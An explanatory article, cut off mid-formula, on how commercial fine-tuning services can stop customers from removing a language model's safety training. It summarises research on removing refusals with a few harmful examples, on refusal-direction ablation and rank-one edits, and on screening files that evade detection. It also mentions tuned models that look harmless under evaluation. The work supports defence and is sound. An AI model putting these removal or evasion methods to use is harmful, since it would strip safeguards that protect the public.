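# How the design of commercial fine-tuning services limits what customers can undo in safety training

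## How hosted fine-tuning works and where a provider can intervene

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a small, chosen set of examples so that it learns a particular task, format or style. In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer supplies the examples and the provider runs the training on its own machines. A retailer might use one to train a chatbot to answer questions about returns in the house style. OpenAI and Microsoft have sold fine-tuning mainly for closed-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) the provider keeps private. Other services work with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

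Before offering a model to customers, a provider gives it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, a toolkit for comparing defences, point out that the provider does not repeat this expensive training after a customer fine-tunes the model, and so implicitly assumes that the refusals will survive. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, give reason to doubt that assumption. They found that even training samples with nothing harmful in them can weaken the safety of a model that already follows instructions. In January 2024, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, even though customers have no direct access to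 the parameters.

Researchers usually measure the damage as a harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. If a model answers 6 of 200 such requests before tuning and 70 afterwards, its rate has risen from 3% to 35%. Even a well-trained model answers a few, so the rate before tuning matters. The method of counting also matters. Hossain and colleagues use one measure that counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, and another in which a language model grades replies from 1 to 5. They also looked at 24 recently published defences and found that over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence shared. Rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking safeguards.

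### One job from upload to live use

A provider can intervene before any data arrives, by deciding who may open an account and which models they may tune. OpenAI, for example, is winding its service down and no longer admits new customers. Once the retailer has an account, it prepares a text file in which each line holds a customer's question and the reply the retailer wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the guide to the company's main method, gives a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

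The provider can then screen the file against limits it sets. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a notice from the GPT-4o period, the company checks training data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm before training starts. If the file exceeds the permitted severity, the job fails, the customer receives a message listing the categories, and Microsoft does not charge for the job. OpenAI also screens files. A customer's forum post, *Fine-tuning blocked*, reproduces an error message in which OpenAI's moderation system rejects a file because too many examples break the company's usage policies.

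The customer next chooses a training method from those described in OpenAI's *Model optimization*. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer provides example answers and the model learns to imitate them. Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and shifts the model towards the better one. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a grader defined by the customer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A provider can withhold a method or limit it to certain models. OpenAI, for example, offers reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, a reasoning model. The method also affects what there is to screen, because a supervised file contains the answers the model will learn, while in a reinforcement job the grader determines much of what the model learns.

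Fine-tuning usually leaves the original model unchanged. A language model consists largely of big grids of numbers called weight matrices, and changing all of them for every customer would be slow and costly. Many services instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps those matrices fixed and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, whose effect combines with theirs. The adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change a matrix. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* gives speed and affordability as the reasons for using LoRA, so any protection that comes from an adapter's small size is a by-product of making training faster and cheaper.

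The customer and the provider each control part of this stage. Microsoft's customers can set the number of epochs (full passes over the dataset), the batch size (how many examples go into each training step) and a multiplier on the learning rate, which scales how far each step moves the parameters. Microsoft's list of settings does not include rank. A sample job in OpenAI's documentation has the same three settings. It ran for ten epochs on a tiny file, trained on 1,700 tokens (word fragments) in total and finished in about a quarter of an hour. The provider could narrow the range it permits for any of these settings. Because the customer never sees the training code, the provider could also change the run itself, for instance by mixing its own examples of refusals into the retailer's data. Both companies also accept an already tuned model as the starting point for another job, so a limit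 on a single job does not by itself limit the total amount of training.

When training ends, the provider can test the tuned model before letting anyone use it. OpenAI tests in 13 categories of harm, including self-harm instructions and propaganda, and blocks deployment if too many answers fail in any one category. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and checks for the same four kinds of content as in the training data. Customers cannot change Microsoft's thresholds. Both services also save usable copies of the model, called checkpoints, at the end of training epochs, so a release test has to cover those too. Microsoft runs its safety evaluations before releasing a checkpoint from a paused job.

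If the model passes, the retailer gets a model name to use in its requests. The parameters stay on the provider's servers, so every question and answer passes through the provider's systems, which can filter them. Microsoft blocks prompts and answers above a severity threshold, and customers can configure this policy, unlike the one used in the release test. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a stricter arrangement for GPT-5 and later models. The company sorts requests by risk, warns an organisation that repeatedly crosses a high threshold, and cuts off its access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning covers the older GPT-4.1 family, so this arrangement may not apply to a customer's tuned model.

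### Accidents, removed refusals and new skills

The retailer in this example means no harm, so if its chatbot starts answering dangerous questions, that is an accident. This can happen because the retailer's transcripts contain abuse that nobody noticed, but it can also happen with clean data. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes both cases by the fraction *p* of the dataset that is harmful, with *p* = 0 for ordinary, benign fine-tuning. The provider also has a stake in the outcome, because it runs the tuned model on its servers and delivers the harmful answer itself. The survey considers a customer who uploads harmful data to get the provider into legal trouble.

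A different customer wants to remove the model's refusals. This customer doesn't need to teach the model anything about weapons or malware. The model may have learned a good deal about both from its original training data, and removing the refusals makes it give out information that safety training taught it to withhold.

A third kind of customer wants the model to do something dangerous that it cannot yet do, such as finding flaws in a certain type of software or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. Removing the model's refusals would not give it the missing ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers worked on refusals and ability separately. They first produced a version of the company's open-weight model gpt-oss that refused almost nothing, without hurting its general performance. They then tried to raise its skill in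 biology and hacking, which was harder. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger gpt-oss model did not reach the company's "High" level of biological, chemical or cyber capability even after adversarial training with OpenAI's own tools.

Thinking Machines, a San Francisco company that sells fine-tuning, got a compatible result with its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no new help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks, and remained comparable to open-weight models already in circulation. In both cases a company was testing its own model while deciding whether to release it, and Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling was not at the frontier, so the results are less reassuring about more capable models. The same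 essay mentions Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and someone who removed the refusals from a model like that would have little need to teach it hacking.

These differences determine which restrictions can work. Screening the training file should catch crude attempts to remove refusals, because the examples show a model complying with harmful requests. It can do little when clean data weakens safety training by accident, because the file contains nothing harmful to find. For dangerous skills, the screener has to distinguish hazardous technical material from ordinary science, which is difficult. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists this as an open research problem, noting that the effect of any one document is hard to predict and that good labels often require scarce expertise.

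A tight limit on the amount of training might make it harder to teach a model new skills while leaving its refusals exposed, because a new skill should take more examples and more change to the model than a shift in its willingness to answer. The same limit would hamper a hospital or engineering firm with a legitimate but difficult task. Mixing refusal examples into the training data addresses only the model's willingness to answer, and a model can keep refusing in general while it becomes more competent at something dangerous.

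Release tests are best suited to accidental changes, since the retailer has no reason to hide them and would want to know. A customer who makes changes deliberately may hide them. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a tuned model can look harmless under evaluation but behave harmfully in conditions only the customer knows. OpenAI's 13 test categories measure only whether a model's answers contain prohibited kinds of content, not how capable it has become at biology or hacking. Filters on live use work regardless of how the refusals disappeared, as long as the provider runs the model. Rules about who may open an account can keep out or deter people with bad intentions, but they do not help the well-meaning retailer.

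### Services that let customers take the weights away

Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, divides control differently. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* describes it as a managed service for people who want to train open-weight models without running the hardware. The first models came from Meta and Alibaba, and LoRA lets several customers' jobs share the same machines. Tinker launched in a closed beta in 2025 and opened to everyone that December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). In July 2026 the company added Inkling and also put the model's full weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

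Tinker customers do much of the work that OpenAI and Microsoft do for their customers. Instead of just submitting a file, the customer writes the training program and calls Tinker's functions to compute changes to the parameters, apply them, sample answers, and save progress. In the opening example of Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook*, the customer chooses the base model and sets the adapter's rank to 32. Because the customer decides what the training run consists of, the provider has less room to build safeguards into it. Thinking Machines can still monitor what happens on its machines, and its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give it the right, but not the obligation, to do so. The terms also let it suspend customers who break the rules.

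The customer can then take the trained weights elsewhere. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to export and download them, and either merge them into a standalone model or keep them as an adapter that runs on top of the base model. An adapter is useless without its base model. Only the provider has an authorised copy of a closed-weight base model, but anyone can download an open-weight one, so a customer with an adapter for an open-weight model can run the fine-tuned model without Tinker.

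Once a customer exports the model, the provider's technical control ends. The provider's filters run on its own servers, and the customer's requests no longer go there. Closing the account does not delete the customer's files. The customer can train the model again elsewhere, with no screening or release test, and can pass it to others. A provider could test a model before allowing export, but it cannot recall the model if the test misses something. The provider's remaining control is contractual. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers Inkling's weights and modified versions of them, and forbids attempts to disable or remove measures built into them. The provider can enforce these terms only if it finds out about a breach.

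Thinking Machines says that fine-tuning services allow more misuse than ordinary access to a model but less than releasing its weights, because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. The provider keeps these controls only while the tuned model stays hosted. They also matter less when the base model's weights are public, since a customer whom Tinker, the company's service, turns away can tune the same model on rented hardware. Restricting such a service takes away convenience and cheap computing power, which may stop a casual abuser. When a model's weights are closed and only one service tunes it, the provider can prevent a customer from tuning it at all.

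### Judging a restriction

Any restriction on fine-tuning should be judged by how much it reduces harm, which customers it works against, and how much it hinders honest ones. Researchers already use most of these criteria. Hossain and colleagues ask that a defence keep the harmful-response rate low after tuning, which they call resistance, and keep accuracy on the customer's task normal, which they call stability. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence, likewise defines the provider's problem as countering harmful data without degrading the benign task. Customers' intentions need to be considered separately because a safeguard can prevent accidental loss of safety training but fail against someone trying to get round it. For a customer who wants a dangerous skill, the harmful-response rate is the wrong measure, and the test has to compare what the model can do before and after tuning.

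Besides losing accuracy, honest customers can have their training jobs blocked. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for help after its "responsible AI" checks flagged 70 examples of violence and stopped a job. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier that needed those examples. It already had permission to change the filters on live use, but not the training checks. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* said that OpenAI's own moderation model had found nothing wrong with the rejected file. Outsiders cannot check that account, but it shows another problem for customers, who do not know what to fix when they cannot tell why a job failed.

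When few customers mean harm, even an auditor with a low false-positive rate can flag far more honest jobs than adversarial ones. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* tested an automated auditor that caught 56.2% of adversarial jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. As an illustration, if 100 of 100,000 jobs were adversarial, the auditor would catch about 56 of them and flag about 999 honest jobs, or roughly 18 for each adversarial job caught. A provider might accept that ratio if an employee reviews each flagged job. If flagged jobs are rejected automatically, nearly all the rejected customers would be honest, and 44 adversarial jobs would still go through.

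## How little training it takes to weaken refusals

Researchers began testing commercial fine-tuning services in 2023, soon after OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found that a handful of examples could remove most of a model's refusals. These results come from that year's models and screening, so they are a poor guide to what a customer could do today. They did prompt most of the later work on why refusals are so fragile.

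### Tests of OpenAI's service in 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples for five epochs, for less than $0.20. They then sent it 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers graded 5, the most harmful grade, rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. With 100 examples it was only slightly higher, at 91.8%. Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, was somewhat harder to change. Training on ten examples, which updated the model's parameters only five times, raised its share from 0.3% to 50%, and training on 50 examples raised it to 80%.

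OpenAI already screened training files, but as far as the researchers could tell, its system did not react to any of these jobs. When they ran the set of 100 examples through other filters, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers, while GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the worst grade. A much stricter screen was therefore possible at the time. It would still have missed some jobs, because the researchers also wrote ten examples that neither the moderation tools nor GPT-4 flagged, and fine-tuning on these raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

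Fine-tuning also weakened GPT-4's refusals, although people might have expected the more capable model to be more robust. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested it in cooperation with OpenAI for *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of safety training.) Training on 340 examples raised the share of 59 test requests that GPT-4 complied with from 6.8% to 94.9%. Before fine-tuning, it had complied with four, some of which may not have broken OpenAI's rules, such as a request for an article promoting gambling. About 30 examples worked nearly as well, although more of the resulting answers included some discouragement. The researchers put the total cost at under $245, most of it for preparing the data. Training accounted for about $63, which they extrapolated from GPT-3.5 prices because OpenAI did not yet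 sell GPT-4 tuning.

The training hardly changed GPT-4's general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 37% to 35%. These exams do not measure dangerous skills, but the scores are consistent with the idea that the training gave users access to information already in the model and added little new.

Zhan and colleagues told OpenAI what they had found, and OpenAI began to filter some harmful inputs. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023), a report from the research organisation FAR AI, describes a stronger screen. It rejected two openly harmful files that the researchers submitted for GPT-4, as well as the 340 examples from the earlier study. However, a file of 100 benign examples passed and raised GPT-4's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 37.3%. The rate was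 71.2% when the researchers reworded the test requests in a way that barely affected the original model. Another benign file, ten times as large, had almost no effect under either wording.

FAR AI's blog post on the work, *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (2023), gives the headline result as 15 harmful examples or 100 benign ones. The figure of 15 comes from a separate experiment in which GPT-4 learned to spread misinformation about one politician, so it is not an estimate of how many examples it takes to remove refusals.

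### Safety training that works mainly on the first words

One explanation for these results starts from how a language model writes. It produces an answer one token at a time, and each choice depends on the request and on everything it has written so far. The probability of a complete harmful answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(rest of answer | request and first token)

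Training can push this product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The model then almost never begins to comply, but if it did, it would continue much as it would have without safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training largely takes this shortcut.

Refusals tend to open in the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much those words matter, the researchers used the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training and gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

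They also compared the predictions of the safety-trained and base versions at each token of harmful answers, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and tracked how often it complied with harmful requests as its parameters were updated. The rate rose from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Training makes its largest corrections where a model's predictions are furthest from the example. For a safety-trained model and a harmful example, that is at the first few tokens, where safety training had made compliance unlikely. This would explain why refusals weaken so quickly.

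If the account is right, protecting those tokens should preserve the refusals. The researchers tested this with a training objective that let the model's predictions for the first five tokens change only slightly but left later ones almost unrestricted. After training on the same 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary training. A weak limit at every position hardly helped (86.2%). A strong limit at every position kept the rate at 0.5% but made the model nearly untrainable. After tuning on a mathematics dataset, it solved 2.1% of the problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary tuning. In Llama-2, therefore, most of the protection was in the first few tokens, and Gemma gave similar results when the researchers protected its first five.

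*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model can predict much of what follows, so training has little to correct in the later tokens. The proof assumes that, after some point in the answer, the base model gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of its predictions there, which determines how much training can change them, is then smaller than a constant times √(2ε). It shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more certain, so nearly all the learning takes place in the opening. Real answers are less predictable than the proof assumes. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but stayed far below 1, and the researchers treat this as a weaker version of the same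 effect.

Later work has complicated this account. Lyu and colleagues show that a model can still turn to harmful content well after a safe opening, so making the opening more robust is only a partial remedy. How shallow the safety training is also depends on the provider's method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training material in stages suppressed harmful text about 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens as standard preference training did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harmfulness become clearer as a harmful answer grows longer, so the model apparently keeps detecting the harm without acting on it. These signs appear mainly at the special markers that open a model's turn and only weakly in the answer's own words.

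Qi and colleagues tested deeper safety training by training Llama-2 to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. When they then tuned it on a harmless summarisation dataset, its rate of harmful answers was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary model. After tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the rate was still 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary model. Deeper training therefore seems to protect the retailer whose chatbot might lose its refusals by accident much better than it stops a customer who sets out to remove them.

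### A direction for refusal

A second explanation concerns the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to properties of the text, such as its topic or sentiment. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They averaged a model's activity over 128 harmful requests and subtracted the average for 128 harmless ones:

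r = mean activity on harmful requests − mean activity on harmless requests

They calculated this at many places in the model and kept the candidate that worked best. When they removed the part of the activity that lay along r, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added r to the activity, it refused harmless requests too. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying they might be dangerous. The method worked in 13 open-weight models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, MMLU scores changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the change affected willingness far more than knowledge. The researchers could also build the removal into a model permanently with a rank-one change, the smallest an adapter can make, to each of the weight matrices involved.

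If refusal depends on so little, it is less surprising that ten examples can undo it. The training can leave the model's knowledge of weapons or fraud unchanged and only weaken the link between a harmful request and a refusal. This is an inference, because Arditi and colleagues edited their models directly instead of fine-tuning them. They did not test closed-weight models, and they say it is unclear whether the direction stands for refusal itself or for something like "danger". The edit was also less effective when Llama-2 models received Meta's default instructions, which contain safety guidelines. After the edit, the 70-billion-parameter version answered 62.9% of one set of harmful requests without those instructions and 4.4% with them.

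Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 groups of requests that a model might decline, from requests for help with crime to questions too vague to answer, and found a different direction for each group. On a scale where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

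Pushing a model along any of the 11 directions nevertheless made it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it phrased the refusal. Removing the safety direction, by contrast, sharply reduced refusals on safety grounds, while the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. The correction changes little for providers, because the refusals providers care about most still depend on a small part of the model's activity.

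### Damage from ordinary data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues also tested what could happen when customers had no bad intentions. They tuned models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from below 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. In every case they examined, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. The researchers suggested that the models might be losing the effects of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against it.

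The first-words account offers a more specific explanation. Chat models learn to start ordinary answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas a customer's examples usually go straight to the answer. Fine-tuning therefore makes large corrections to the first tokens, and Qi and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, suggest that these corrections also alter the openings of refusals. The timing of the damage supports this explanation. Llama-2's rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten updates on the summarisation dataset, then only to 25.5% by the end of a run of more than 600. Starting with a low learning rate and raising it over those ten updates prevented most of this damage, but did not reduce the damage from the harmful examples.

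Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuning makes models lose the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on benign data, producing 138 tuned versions. For each original model, they fitted probes, which are simple formulas that predict from a model's internal activity whether a request is harmful. They then applied these probes unchanged to the tuned versions.

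At the end of the request, the probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including a version of Ministral-8B, from the French company Mistral, that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. In the versions with weakened refusals, the probes did worse a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins. There they kept a median of only 38% of their original separation between the two kinds of request, and at their original threshold they missed a median of 39% of the harmful ones.

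A probe could still detect from the models' activity which requests were harmful. The change was in the activity at the point where the model generates its first word. Researchers usually measure the refusal direction at or near this point, so the result connects the two explanations. However, a probe shows only what information the activity contains, and the model may not use that information in the way the probe does.

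### Why studies of benign fine-tuning disagree

Not every study finds damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues used LoRA to tune two Llama models and two models from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, for up to five epochs. They used Alpaca and four datasets with checkable answers: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), Science10k (science questions with written reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). They asked each model 1,840 unsafe questions and had Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judge the replies. The table gives the percentage of replies classified as harmful for the tuned version that did best on the task it was tuned for.

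| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Llama 1B became less safe with every dataset, though often only slightly, while the two larger models mostly changed little. Qwen 4B became much safer after training on mathematics (GSM8K) or science (Science10k). The Qwen models' alarming ARC figures are largely a measurement error. ARC trains a model to reply with a single letter, and the tuned models often answered the safety questions in a similar way. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. BoolQ also trains very short replies, so Qwen 4B's apparent improvement there is somewhat doubtful too. Its gains from GSM8K and Science10k are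 more believable.

The training data is probably the most important of several possible reasons why these results differ from the earlier ones. Cao and colleagues counted refusals as weakened when a model complied with at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than before. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of the adapter runs on their seven main models, and training on Dolly did so in 18 of 21, but training on mathematics or medical exam questions mostly did not. After 1,600 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B explained how to plan a bank robbery, but after the same amount of mathematics it still refused. Four of the five datasets in the June study covered narrow tasks of this safer kind.

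The rule has exceptions. Training on mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, an openly developed model, and the summarisation data that greatly weakened Llama-2's refusals was also a narrow task. Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, had no measurable effect on GPT-4's answers to plainly worded requests in FAR AI's tests. A provider therefore cannot tell from the type of dataset alone whether a fine-tuning job is safe.

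The measured change in safety also depends on how safe the model was before tuning and on when it is tested. Qwen 4B gave harmful replies to 27% of the questions before any tuning, so it had far more room to improve than Llama-2-7b-Chat, which began below 1% in the 2023 tests. In the June study, safety generally fell during the first one or two epochs and then recovered, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues could not explain why. The 2023 figures for Alpaca and Dolly come from one-epoch runs, and Qi and colleagues found that longer runs on Alpaca did not necessarily raise the rate of harmful replies further.

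Some of the disagreement is due to chance. Cao and colleagues repeated every job with three random seeds, which set details such as the order of the examples. The three runs typically differed by 5 points in harmful compliance, and in one case by 26. For 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, whether refusals counted as weakened depended on the seed. Many studies run each job only once or a few times, so a small difference between two studies may be random.

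The choice of test can even determine whether a model appears safer or less safe after fine-tuning. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. Scores based on refusals also differ from scores based on harmful content, since a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe, general information. After FAR AI tuned GPT-4 on two benign datasets in succession, the model answered 3.5% of plainly worded harmful requests but 80.8% of reworded ones. Some of the reassuring results on benign data may therefore reflect weak tests.

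The studies indicate that ordinary data often damages refusals, sometimes badly, but nobody can yet predict reliably when it will. They do not give a single figure for the risk to an honest customer. The outcome is much more certain when someone deliberately trains on harmful examples. Such training succeeded in every model these studies tried it on, unless a filter rejected the file or the researchers had altered the training itself.

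### The change that a restriction has to prevent

To protect refusals, a restriction has to prevent a small change that needs very little data. Capping the size of training files would not work, because Qi and colleagues used only 10 examples against GPT-3.5 Turbo. That is also OpenAI's minimum, so a lower cap would rule out every file the service accepts. Price is no obstacle either when the training costs a few cents, or even a few hundred dollars. A limit on the number of updates would have to be extremely low, since six updates on harmful examples were enough to weaken refusals and ten on benign examples caused most of the weakening, while a customer with a real task usually needs far more.

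Fine-tuning weakens refusals in a fairly predictable place, around the start of the answer, and the model still seems to recognise harmful requests afterwards. A provider that controls the training run can therefore try to protect the model's behaviour there and let training change the rest. The success of the five-token limit suggests that this can work without much loss to the customer, at least in small models.

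These experiments removed refusals from models whose other abilities stayed about the same. None of them shows how much training it would take to teach a model a dangerous skill it lacks.

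## What a limit on adapter rank restricts

Training changes only the adapter, and a limit on the adapter's rank restricts the form of the change to each weight matrix but not its size. A tuned model can therefore end up far from the original despite the limit. Even an adapter of rank one, the lowest possible, may be enough to suppress refusals.

### The arithmetic of an adapter

A weight matrix W takes a list of numbers x, which represents a token at some stage of the model's processing, and turns it into another list, Wx. LoRA replaces W with

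W' = W + (α/r)BA

W is the original matrix, which stays fixed, and W' is the matrix the tuned model uses. A and B are the two smaller matrices that training adjusts, r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the adapter's contribution. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. In *LoRA*, the Microsoft paper that introduced the method, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) started A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA was zero at first and the tuned model began as an exact copy of the original.

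The change has rank at most r because of the shapes of A and B. A first reduces x to r numbers. Each of those numbers then multiplies one column of B, so for any input at all, the change to the output is a weighted sum of the same r columns. Written out in full,

BA = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + bᵣaᵣᵀ

where b₁ is the first column of B, a₁ᵀ is the first row of A, and so on. (The raised T marks a list written as a row.) Each term is a column multiplied by a row, which can push the output along only one line. A sum of r such terms therefore covers at most r independent directions, and fewer if some of the columns overlap.

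The adapter is also much smaller than the matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives its parameter count as r × (inputs + outputs), where r is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 parameters, while its adapter has 131,072 at rank 16, or 0.78% of the matrix's total, and 8,192 at rank 1, or 0.05%. These percentages describe how much there is to train and store, but they are a poor guide to how differently the model will behave.

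### Directions, size and layers

A rank limit restricts how many directions an adapter can change in each of the model's matrices. It doesn't restrict how large the changes are or how many matrices the adapter covers, and the adapter's effect depends on those too.

The rank of a change to W doesn't determine its size. Multiplying every number in W by 1.001 would normally be a change of full rank, 4,096, yet the output would differ by only a tenth of a percent. A rank-one change can be far larger, because doubling every number in B doubles the change without affecting its rank.

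The size of the change to the parameters depends partly on α and the learning rate. Hu and colleagues note that, with the Adam optimiser they used, adjusting α has roughly the same effect as adjusting the learning rate. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* states more exactly that the size of the first changes depends on the product of α, the learning rate for B and the scale of A's random starting numbers. A provider that wants to limit the size of the change therefore has to consider α and the learning rate together. Even then, a longer run can move the parameters further.

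Lowering the rank r does not necessarily make the change to the weights smaller, because the formula divides by r. With α at 32, the value Thinking Machines used, the multiplier α/r is 2 at rank 16 and 32 at rank 1. The adapter's contribution is in effect an average of r terms multiplied by α, and an average doesn't tend to shrink when it has fewer terms. In the company's experiments, adapters of different ranks learned at almost exactly the same pace at the start of training, though their learning curves separated later.

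Rank seems to make the least difference early in training, and Qi and colleagues saw refusals collapse within six updates, so a limit on rank may do little to prevent that collapse. This is an inference from two separate results, since Thinking Machines measured how well models predicted their training text and did not test refusals.

The pattern also depends on the usual scaling. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that how the best learning rate changes with rank depends on the adapter's starting values and scaling factor. Together AI, which sells fine-tuning of open-weight models, sets α to twice the rank by default. Under the standard formula, this fixes the multiplier at 2, so a lower-rank adapter should make a smaller change at first. A customer who sets α separately would lose that side effect.

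The effect of a rank limit also depends on how many matrices the adapter changes, and which ones. A limit of rank 1 applies to each matrix separately, and Llama-3.1-8B has more than 200 of them. An adapter covering them all can make a different one-direction change in each, and the changes in earlier layers affect later ones. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which let a token draw on the tokens before it. Thinking Machines found that this choice limited learning. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward matrices, which process each token on its own, even though both kinds of adapter had about a quarter of a billion parameters.

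A limit on each job may not cap the total number of directions either. Some services can merge a finished adapter into the base weights and train a new one on the result, so the ranks of successive changes can add up. Together AI documents this merging. Google also lets customers tune a tuned Gemini model again and choose an adapter size for the new job, according to Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models*.

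### Suppressing a direction takes rank one

Arditi and colleagues stopped open-weight models from refusing by removing a single direction from their internal activity. Let u be a list of numbers of length 1 that points in the direction to suppress. Then uᵀWx is a single number, the amount of u in the matrix's output, and subtracting that much of u gives

W'x = Wx − u(uᵀWx) = (W − u(uᵀW))x

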